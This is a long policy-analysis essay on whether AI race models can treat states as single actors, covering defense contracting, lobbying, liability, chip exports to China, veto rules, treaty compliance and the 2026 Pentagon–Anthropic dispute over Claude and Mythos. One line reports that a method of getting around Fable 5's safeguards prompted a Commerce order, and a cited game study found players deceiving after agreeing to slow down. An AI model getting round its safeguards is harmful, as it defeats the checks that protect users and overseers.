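In *Why We Buy the Weapons We Do* (1973), the political scientist James Kurth described what he called the follow-on imperative. When a major American aerospace production line was about to finish one large order, the government usually gave it another, often for a more advanced version of the same kind of weapon. General Dynamics' line in Texas went from the B-58 bomber to the F-111, and Lockheed's line in Georgia went from the C-141 transport plane to the C-5A.

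If a government orders new weapons whenever old contracts run out, whatever its rival is doing, the rival may take each new weapon as a sign that the race is speeding up. But a state acting as a single rational actor might also order this way, either to keep production lines open in case of war or because a firm that has just built one transport plane may well be the best choice to build the next. The timing of the orders therefore can't show whether the state is acting as a single rational actor.

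AI suppliers have their own kind of follow-on contract, although software has no assembly line to keep busy. Under "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many purchasing rules, the Pentagon can pay for a prototype and then move to production without another competition. Spending on these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Follow-on production spending under them rose from $1.2 billion in fiscal year 2021 to $2.2 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2026.

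This route helps small firms survive the long wait between a successful prototype and a regular contract. It also gives them a strong reason to show quick results, because the steady money comes later. Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon purchasing who encouraged some use of these agreements, told the Bulletin that they risk corruption and contracts too poorly written to hold a supplier to account.

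### Contracts, lobbying and jobs

Military AI is still a small part of Pentagon spending. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for nine notable AI firms in the last fiscal year, about 0.6 percent of its budget of nearly $1 trillion. The table compares two of the fastest-growing suppliers with the two largest traditional contractors, using figures from Toh and Ayoub. The last column is calculated from the other two.

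| Company | Defense revenue, fiscal 2025 | Lobbying, 2025 | Lobbying per $1,000 of defense revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | $0.15 |
| RTX | $35 billion | $10.6 million | $0.30 |
| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | $1.86 |
| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | $4.87 |

Palantir, which sells software for analyzing data and choosing targets, spent about 30 times as much on lobbying per dollar of defense revenue as Lockheed Martin did. The comparison is rough, since Palantir also has civilian business to lobby about. Palantir's defense revenue typically grew by 54 percent a year between 2016 and 2025, and Anduril's by 143 percent.

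Contract announcements make the sums look larger because they usually give the most the government may spend, not the amount it has committed to spend. The Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir, which replaced 75 contracts, is worth up to $10 billion over 10 years. That year OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google also won awards worth up to $800 million in total to develop military uses of their models.

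The nine firms in the Bulletin's analysis raised their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, they and their employees also gave about 60 percent more to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy. This doesn't show that lobbying won them contracts, because a firm with more contracts also has more to lobby about. Anduril may also be building support by spreading its work across congressional districts, as older contractors have done. It has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and plans more in Ohio and Rhode Island.

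People also move between the companies and the government. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army in September 2025, responsible for its business operations and purchasing strategy. He said he would give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most matters affecting the company. The Army commissioned four technology executives, including Palantir's Shyam Sankar, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on AI. It says they will have no part in its contracts.

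Such rules can stop an official from steering a contract to a former employer, but they do less about beliefs that officials share with contractors. Someone who has spent years selling autonomous weapons may sincerely think that the Army needs more of them, and the Army may have hired that person because few of its own staff understand the technology.

### When the seller knows more than the buyer

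*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) argues that a government can't both get the most out of expert suppliers and control them closely. Tight control wastes some of their expertise, while loose control may lead to poor work, or to technology that the government doesn't want or that reaches a rival.

The US Army ran into this problem in the 2000s with Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The Army treated its main contractor, Boeing, more as a partner than as a supplier. Critics said this made oversight hard, particularly because the government was short of skilled staff. The Army eventually canceled the program.

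AI probably makes the problem worse. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, reviewed how well suppliers were following its guidelines on responsible AI. Toh and Ayoub report that suppliers tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check, and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit took the guidelines off its website in 2025.

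Buying from several companies helps less if they depend on one another. Saildrone and Shield AI, which sell unmanned boats and aircraft to the military, both rely on Palantir for key components. A fault in one company's software could affect weapons that appear to come from independent suppliers.

Johansen and Kruck expect governments to regulate suppliers strictly when technology is changing fast and foreign competition is strong. Both conditions hold now, yet since 2025 the Pentagon has cut back its testing office and loosened its purchasing rules. Supplier influence might explain this, or the defense secretary might sincerely believe that delay is the greater danger.

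### Who pays for an accident

American law protects military suppliers from some of the cost of accidents. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and the copilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

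1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

The third condition gives a supplier a reason to report known dangers, but no reason to look for new ones. A company that tests its AI system thoroughly may find faults that it must then disclose, which could lose it the order.

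The rule might still protect AI companies less than it protects helicopter makers, since nobody can write precise specifications for everything a learning system will do. The Court also said the defense would not cover a stock helicopter ordered by model number, because the government would have no particular interest in the design of its hatch. A general-purpose AI model that the Pentagon buys off the shelf looks similar. If courts agree, the Pentagon's move toward commercial products will leave suppliers more exposed to lawsuits.

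The Court recently refused to widen the protection. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of the Fluor Corporation killed five people with a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because the company had supervised him poorly. When a wounded soldier sued, Fluor argued that federal law barred lawsuits over combat activities. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Court held 6–3 that the suit could go ahead because the government had neither ordered nor authorized what Fluor did.

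The dissenting Supreme Court justices warned that negligence suits against military contractors would interfere with the government's ability to wage war. Congress could still pass a law to block these suits, as it has for contractors in atomic weapons testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026).

After these rulings, a supplier that ignores the military's safety instructions can expect lawsuits, while one that follows an order to take fewer precautions probably has a defense. This seems fair to the supplier, but the government is immune from claims over wartime combat activities, so victims may have nobody to sue if the government chose the risk.

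Liability also deters a company less when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Investors valued Anduril at $60 billion in 2026. If one of its systems caused $1 trillion of damage, the company could lose no more than about 6 percent of that sum, even if a court held it fully responsible. For a disaster on the scale that race models assume, lawsuits would hardly change a supplier's incentives.

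### Do firms use China to resist safety rules?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies have used the supposed race with China to lower the standard of safety for military systems. They compare the companies' approach with that of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought engineers should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies now both estimate the risks and decide which to accept, and they accuse some AI safety organizations of helping them.

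If they are right, suppliers partly choose the "safety level" in a race model. Their paper is mainly an argument about standards, though, and doesn't test what motivates the companies.

Lobbying offers more direct evidence of companies' motives. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion article from before Trump's second term, says that Meta spent more than $85 million on a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The investor Marc Andreessen said that officials who favored regulation changed their tone when he brought up China. The article adds that companies relied heavily on economic arguments against a California safety bill, while the China argument seemed especially effective in Washington. This suggests that companies choose whichever argument works on their audience. It doesn't show that they disbelieve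 what they say, and the article accepts that the desire for profit is often mixed with a desire to support American power.

The firms answer that the old rules are themselves a danger. Sankar argues that mergers among defense contractors and a slow bureaucracy have weakened the United States against China, and that faster purchasing would help deter a war. Palantir can cite its 2016 lawsuit against the Army, which it had to bring before it could win a contract, under a law that requires the Pentagon to consider commercial products first. Its founders also chose defense work in 2003, when much of Silicon Valley avoided it, so their views don't look newly invented to win orders.

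Both sides could be partly right. Some rules may keep out useful products without improving safety, but tests that find dangerous faults also take time, and suppliers have a financial reason to call both bureaucracy.

### Selling chips to China

Sales of AI chips to China offer a better test, because a supplier's profits seem to conflict with its country's lead. A government that wanted above all to win would presumably refuse to allow them. The sales could also raise the risk of disaster by narrowing the lead. In the first race example, cutting the frontrunner's lead from 0.3 to 0.2 doubled that risk to 50 percent.

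The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration also stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts how the administration reversed that decision three months later. In January 2026 the administration began considering applications to export the more powerful H200 case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that this followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang.

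Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba among the approvals, which ran from December 2025 through May 2026. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are labeled "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many chips arrived.

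Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. It gave no reason, but Beijing had restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. US approval therefore no longer guarantees a sale. Some members of Congress want new export limits, according to *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026). Senators are also questioning Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the sales, according to *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (Scripps News, 2026).

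The strategic case for selling chips to China is that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Lutnick made this argument on television in July 2025. The sales also pay for American research, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

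This case depends on what China would do without the chips. Suppose selling would cut the American lead to 0.2, but refusing would push China to build its own chips and eventually cut the lead to 0.1. The risk of disaster would be 50 percent with sales and 75 percent without, so a state that cared only about safety and winning would sell. If Huawei couldn't expand that fast, the same state would refuse. The wide disagreement among official estimates of Huawei's output therefore matters a great deal.

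Beijing's import restrictions can support arguments for or against selling American chips to China. They suggest that Chinese leaders agree with supporters of sales that American chips would hold back China's own industry. But it is hard to make China dependent on those chips if it limits its purchases to avoid dependence.

A single rational state could have chosen to allow the sales, so supplier interest isn't needed to explain the policy, but it probably helps to explain the timing. The strategic position can hardly have changed much in the three months between the ban on the H20 and its reversal, although trade talks with China were also under way. The government approved about a quarter of the chips requested, which suggests that it doesn't simply do what Nvidia asks, unless it was still considering the rest. Records of what officials advised before and after Nvidia's lobbying would be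 much better evidence of the company's influence than the number of approvals.

Nvidia's interest also differs from that of a company that sells mainly to the Pentagon, because Washington's fear of China helps weapons makers but hurts chipmakers with Chinese customers. Modelers would therefore be wrong to add "industry" to a race model as one more player that always favors racing.

### Suppliers that are more careful than the military

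A company with many civilian customers may be more cautious than its military buyer. Suppose a firm earns 2 percent of its revenue from the armed forces and the rest from civilians. If a military scandal drove away 5 percent of its civilian business, it would lose 4.9 percent of its revenue, more than twice what the military pays it. Lauren Dailey, a former purchasing specialist at the Defense Innovation Unit, said in 2021 that in Silicon Valley the Pentagon was "not even an important minority buyer". A company that sells almost entirely to the military lacks this reason for caution.

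Employees can have a similar effect, since skilled AI engineers are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against its part in Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone footage with AI, and Google didn't renew its contract. More recently, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 from OpenAI signed a letter supporting such limits for their own companies' models.

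Staff and executives may also want different things. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that OpenAI employees are backing a political committee that wants stronger AI rules. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped create another that opposes candidates who want to slow AI down.

One supplier's caution does little if the military can easily find another. Project Maven continued after Google left, with Palantir, Amazon and others doing the work, and it is now a permanent program. A refusal matters more when the military has no good substitute, so the dependence that lets a supplier hide faults can also let it insist on precautions. But a supplier may not stay willing to insist on them. Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons in 2025, and in spring 2026 it signed an agreement to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

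## How several offices' choices become national policy

A cautious supplier, an eager air force and a president worried about an election may all have a say over the same AI system. Even if each wanted only what was best for the country, they could disagree about how much care that requires. National policy would then depend on the rule that combines their choices. Race models contain no such rule because they treat each state as a single decision-maker.

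### Who can say yes and who can say no

Suppose three offices favor safety levels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If any of them can deploy a system alone, the least careful office does so and national safety is 0.3. If a majority decides, national safety is 0.6, because two offices prefer 0.6 to anything lower and two prefer it to anything higher. If all three must consent, and each refuses any system below its preferred safety level, national safety is 0.9.

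In the table, these offices are in charge of the frontrunner from the first race example, where the lead was 0.3, both sides' enmity was 0.4 and the state-level optimum was 0.75.

| Rule | Frontrunner's safety level | Winner | Risk of disaster | Frontrunner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any office can deploy alone | 0.3 | Frontrunner | 70% | 0.30 |
| Majority | 0.6 | Frontrunner | 40% | 0.60 |
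| All must consent | 0.9 | Laggard, at just under 0.6 | 40% | 0.36 |

A modeler who replaced the three offices with one player holding their average view, 0.6, would be right only about majority rule. They would overestimate the frontrunner's safety where any office can act alone and underestimate it where all must agree. Requiring all three to agree leaves the risk to the world at 40 percent, the same as under majority rule, because the frontrunner becomes so careful that the laggard overtakes it.

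If the lagging country has an office that can deploy on its own at a safety level of 0.3, that country will beat a frontrunner that chose 0.75, and the risk will be 70 percent. A frontrunner that knew about this office would have to cut its level to 0.6 to stay ahead, even if everyone else in the lagging government was content to lose.

The rule for combining the offices' choices matters even when the offices want the same thing but sometimes misjudge a system. Suppose each of five offices has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, independently of the others. If any office can deploy the system alone, there is a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one will. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Requiring all five to agree cuts the chance to one in 100,000. But if each office also has a 10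 percent chance of objecting to a safe system, the same requirement blocks 41 percent of safe systems.

### Vetoes and the status quo

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences diverge. He found, for example, that in Western Europe in the 1980s, coalitions whose parties differed widely passed fewer important labor laws than other governments.

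Vetoes protect existing policy, whether or not it is safe. Suppose each of the three offices can block a change to the country's required safety level. If the current requirement is 0.9, the most careful office will block any cut. If it is 0.3, the least careful office will block any increase, although the other two want one. If it is 0.2, all three would agree to some increase, but the least careful office would block anything above 0.4, because that would be further than 0.2 is from its preferred level of 0.3.

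The effect of vetoes inside the government on a new technology therefore depends on the default. Vetoes tend to leave developers free if they may deploy unless the government stops them, but hold them back if they need a license. In May 2026 President Trump scrapped a draft order that would have made AI companies submit their models for a safety review, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. David Sacks, who had run the administration's AI policy, was among those who persuaded him. Sacks had no formal veto, but because the order would have changed the default, he only had to help stop it.

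Tsebelis also argues that judges and officials have more freedom when veto players disagree, because overruling them requires the veto players to agree. A divided government may therefore make much of its AI policy through agency orders and court rulings.

### Trading support

Offices rarely decide one question at a time, and an office may accept a program it dislikes in return for one it wants. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder uses such bargains to explain why some great powers expanded until they had provoked more enemies than they could defeat. In his account, narrow groups shared power in these countries. Each had much to gain from one policy and would bear only a small part of the resulting burden, so the groups supported one another's programs.

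Snyder's main example is Germany before the First World War. The navy and heavy industry got a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. Landowners got tariffs on grain, which angered Russia, and the army got a war plan built on a rapid offensive. Together, these programs helped make enemies of Britain, Russia and France, though none of the groups had set out to antagonize all three. In 1936, Japan's leaders similarly approved both the army's ambitions on the Asian mainland and the navy's ambitions to the south.

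Suppose each of three offices wants its own AI weapon. For each weapon built, the office that runs it gains 5, the other two offices lose 1 each, and the rest of the country loses 6. Each office would most like to have its own weapon and no others. If they trade support, the country builds three weapons, although each office wanted only one. Each office still gains 3 overall, while the rest of the country loses 18.

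Giving each office a veto produced the highest safety level when the offices had one question to settle, but it would not prevent this outcome, because all three consent and the people who bear most of the harm have no say. The risks also add up. If each office insists on a safety level of 0.8 for its own weapon and ignores the others, the chance that all three avoid disaster is 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

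Snyder thought such bargains were most dangerous where a few concentrated interests held power. He expected them to do less harm in democracies, where voters who bear the burden can object, and under a unified leadership such as the Soviet Politburo. He also argued that groups justify their programs with claims about the rival, such as that it backs down only when threatened, and may come to believe them. Fareed Zakaria objected in a 1992 review that great powers have often profited from expansion, so some of what Snyder attributes to domestic bargains may have been an ordinary response to growing power. Similarly, a country may have three AI weapons programs because its offices agreed to support one another's projects, or because it needed all three.

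### Races inside a state

Offices that won't cooperate may race one another. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can represent services or laboratories in the same country, and adding teams usually raises the risk. The table shows results from their formulas with enmity set to 0.5. Capability ranges either from 0 to 0.4, where cutting corners matters a great deal, or from 0 to 5, where skill matters much more.

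| What teams know | Two teams, up to 0.4 | Five teams, up to 0.4 | Two teams, up to 5 | Five teams, up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 60% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 82% | 89% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Every team's | 73% | 87% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams makes the race safer only when capabilities vary widely and each team knows just its own, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one. With these numbers, five teams are safer than two once capability can exceed about 3.8. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting teams up would help only in special cases, and only if the new teams could forget what they knew about one another.

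The model fits services that are building the same system, like the army and navy in the earlier example. Their race can matter more than the race with a foreign rival. Suppose the leading service is 0.3 ahead of a foreign rival with an enmity of 0.4, which would allow a safety level of 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If a second service at home is only 0.1 behind and has an enmity of 0.3 toward the first, the leading service can maintain a safety level of only 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. Because the second service is much closer behind, any domestic enmity above about 0.13 lowers safety. A foreign analyst who assumed a single actor would conclude from the low safety level that the country feared a rival with an enmity of 0.9.

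The model fits less well where services build different systems for different missions. In the formulas, each new team brings its own capability, but a government that starts a second program usually divides the same engineers and chips between the two, which could slow both and shrink the country's lead. The formulas also include only the danger from the winner's system, but a navy that finishes second will often deploy its system anyway. If each of two systems independently has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, deploying both raises the risk to 19 percent. Unlike two countries, two services have a common superior who can merge their programs.

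### When every agency has to comply

An agreement between countries to slow down or take more care would bind many agencies. If five agencies each comply independently with probability 0.95, all five comply only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). With ten agencies, the figure is 60 percent. For all five to comply 95 percent of the time, each would have to be about 99 percent reliable.

This weakens the kind of restraint that the many-round RAND model relies on. If the other country responds to any violation by racing permanently, restraint would last 20 rounds on average when a single agency has a 95 percent chance of complying in each round. With five such agencies, it would last between four and five rounds. A more forgiving response would make restraint last longer but also give more chances to a government that wanted to cheat.

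A violation is also weaker evidence of what a rival's leaders intend when any of several agencies could have committed it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the leaders plan to cheat, and that a violation is certain if they do. If an honest country acts as one player that slips 5 percent of the time, a violation raises the chance that the leaders are cheating to 69 percent. If it has five agencies that each independently slip 5 percent of the time, the chance rises only to 33 percent. Violations by two or more of the five would raise it to 83 percent, assuming that cheating leaders would involve at least two. Inspectors should therefore find out how many agencies were involved, as well as whether anyone broke the agreement.

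Inspectors would need access to the agencies themselves. If one of five agencies is cheating, inspectors who visit one at random have a 20 percent chance of picking the right one, and visiting three raises the chance to 60 percent. Diplomats' assurances are no substitute for these visits, as the Soviet biological weapons program showed.

All of this assumes that agencies fail to comply independently of one another. If they all follow one office, the chance that every agency complies can be as high as 95 percent, but a violation is then much stronger evidence about that office.

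Leaders who do intend to cheat can also blame a subordinate. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't allow one. Six years later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation and said the country's leaders had needed time to learn the whole truth. But according to later accounts by Soviet officials, senior leaders had approved the site knowing it broke the treaty, because a legal site farther north would have cost more.

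International law keeps the unitary-actor assumption. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what its agencies do even when they exceed their instructions. That gives leaders a reason to control their agencies. A rival can hold a state responsible and still doubt that its leaders ordered the violation. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a standing commission where each could raise questions about the other's compliance with their arms control agreements before deciding how to respond.

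*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which people played governments and AI companies. It reports that deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down, and that companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. These findings are based on the recollections of the people who ran the games, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would.

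### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In the same games, American companies and leaders often clashed over autonomous weapons but settled by trading policy or resources. A real dispute of this kind between the US government and Anthropic ended without a deal in 2026. A lawsuit made much of the record public, and most of the facts up to March come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

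US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see directly how the military used its models. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

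On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply chain risk designation and also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute gave him the power to impose the ban on contractors.

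The president's order offers a rare chance to see how different agencies carry out the same instruction. The order was public and easy to understand, yet compliance, though fast and broad, was uneven. Some agencies acted within hours. The court found that eight civilian agencies, including the State Department and the Treasury, issued orders ending their use of Anthropic's products. Five others, including NASA and the Commerce Department, took steps that the court could not treat as final decisions. Some agencies named in the lawsuit took no relevant action, perhaps because they weren't using Claude.

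At the Pentagon, Under Secretary Emil Michael was both negotiating the contract and assessing the risk. In a March 2 memo, he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence, but the record contains no such assessment.

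The judge, Rita Lin, saw "two separate courses of action" inside the government. This is weak evidence against a single actor, because the same official took part in both, and a single bargainer can threaten and negotiate at the same time. Lin herself thought the government might well have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public. The missing intelligence assessment is better evidence of how decision rules shape policy, because a procedure that required a second office to agree stopped requiring it in practice.

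### Mythos, the NSA and the Commerce Department

On March 26 Lin suspended the president's order and Hegseth's measures. Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and in April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that designation. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology in wartime, in reasoning quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

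Between the two rulings, on April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Around the middle of the month, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, were starting to use it. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a June report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, senior NSA officials argued that fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder without Mythos.

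The NSA's use of Mythos does not show that it defied the president. His order gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products, and by April a court had suspended the order. Officials also said that the NSA had permission to use Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency could not decide on its own to keep the model, either. In late June, parts of the NSA lost access after the White House imposed limits, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

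By then another department had intervened. On June 12 the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details. The company understood the concern to be a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that other companies' models had the same capabilities the method had revealed.

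Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a national security review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Within four months, one department had punished Anthropic for limiting its models too much, and another had suspended the company's newest models, apparently because their safeguards were too weak.

The table sets out what the main participants seem to have wanted and what each could do without the others.

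| Participant | Apparent aim | Could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon leaders | Use AI for any lawful purpose, with no supplier able to refuse | End their own contracts and exclude a supplier, subject to the courts |
| President | Back the Pentagon and assert control over the company | Order all agencies to stop, subject to the courts |
| NSA | Keep Mythos for defending and attacking networks | Argue its case and test the model while it had permission |
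| Commerce Department | Keep advanced models from foreign nationals | Restrict access by letter and lift the restriction |
| Anthropic | Sell to the government while keeping two limits | Refuse the contract terms |
| Courts | Apply the law | Suspend or uphold the orders |

Several offices could stop the use of a model on their own authority, but none could guarantee that its use would continue, much as under the rule that requires every office to consent. In the three-office example, that rule gave the highest safety level because the offices refused to consent without more care. In this case, however, the Pentagon used its refusal against a supplier that wanted limits. The number of offices that can refuse therefore doesn't predict how careful a country will be unless one also knows what each would refuse.

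### One actor changing its mind?

The United States neither used its best model throughout the government nor banned it throughout, although the simplest single-actor account would predict that a country in a close race does the first or, if it thinks the model dangerous, the second. A better version of the account explains a good deal, since a single rational state might drop Anthropic wherever other suppliers could do the work, keep Mythos where nothing else was as good, and stop foreigners from using it. Pentagon officials said they had replaced Claude on nearly all the systems that had used it and had put a version of Google's Gemini into service within four days of its commercial release. They could do both without giving up the NSA's tests.

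The reversals may also have been ordinary policy corrections. Mythos was not yet public when Trump and Hegseth issued their orders, so the government had new information when it began working with the company again in April. Commerce acted quickly on a suspected danger, investigated, and withdrew its order after 18 days, as a careful government might. The Justice Department also corrected the Pentagon. Hegseth's post had forbidden all business with the company, but the department told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

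If a policy change is a correction, the offices should move in the same direction once they have the new information. The June order and its withdrawal look like a correction, although The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the government gave no public explanation for lifting the order. The treatment of the NSA is harder to explain this way. In May, Michael said there was nothing Anthropic could do to regain the Pentagon's favor. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove the company's products from their weapons and control systems by September 1, and within a month it told them to disregard the instruction for now. A Pentagon official called this change temporary and said that the order to remove Anthropic across the department was absolute. Meanwhile, the NSA, which is part of the same department, was testing Mythos against foreign networks.

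A single state might make such an exception deliberately, but it would be odd, because the stated reason for the designation was that Anthropic might sabotage its models, and an intelligence agency would have at least as much to fear from sabotage as an aircraft manufacturer. The exception makes more sense if Pentagon leaders wanted to punish the company, the NSA wanted its model, and neither fully prevailed. This is an inference from their actions, and minutes of the meeting where someone approved the NSA's tests would be much stronger evidence.

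The courts were also divided. On August 27 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It struck down the designation under the first law but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law 2–1, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly during an operation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority considered it the defense secretary's job to weigh the risks of new technology.

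Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear the case. If it does, judges, whom race models leave out, will help decide whether a supplier can refuse to build autonomous weapons and still sell to the Pentagon.

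## When treating the state as one actor is good enough

A race model that included judges, agencies, suppliers and voters would need dozens of numbers that nobody can measure. Armstrong and colleagues' model of two fully informed teams needs only one team's lead and the enmity between the teams. A defender of the unitary-actor assumption can therefore accept that real governments are divided and still argue that the simple model is right often enough.

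### Pressure from outside

Kenneth Waltz made the best-known argument of this kind in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after its own security, whatever its constitution or ideology. States that do this badly suffer, and others copy what works, so very different states come to behave alike. Waltz took the idea partly from economics. An economist can often predict a firm's prices without studying its board meetings, because competition drives out firms that ignore their costs.

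This argument is strong in one direction. In the first race example, a frontrunner that chose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.75 would lose to the laggard. It would lose whether the extra care came from a cautious president or from an agency with a veto, so a modeler doesn't need to know which.

But a frontrunner that chose 0.5 would still win the race, and the extra 25 points of risk would fall on both countries. Competition therefore limits how careful a country can be but doesn't prevent carelessness, and most of the domestic problems that worry people about AI would make a country less careful than the model predicts. Firms also learn from the failures of many competitors over many years, whereas states rarely disappear and a race for a decisive technology might happen only once.

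The pressure also depends on how much a state would suffer by coming second. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Even a state with an enormous economic and military advantage couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, partly because it couldn't test a disarming first strike under real conditions. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state could survive losing the race, so its domestic politics could have more influence on its choices.

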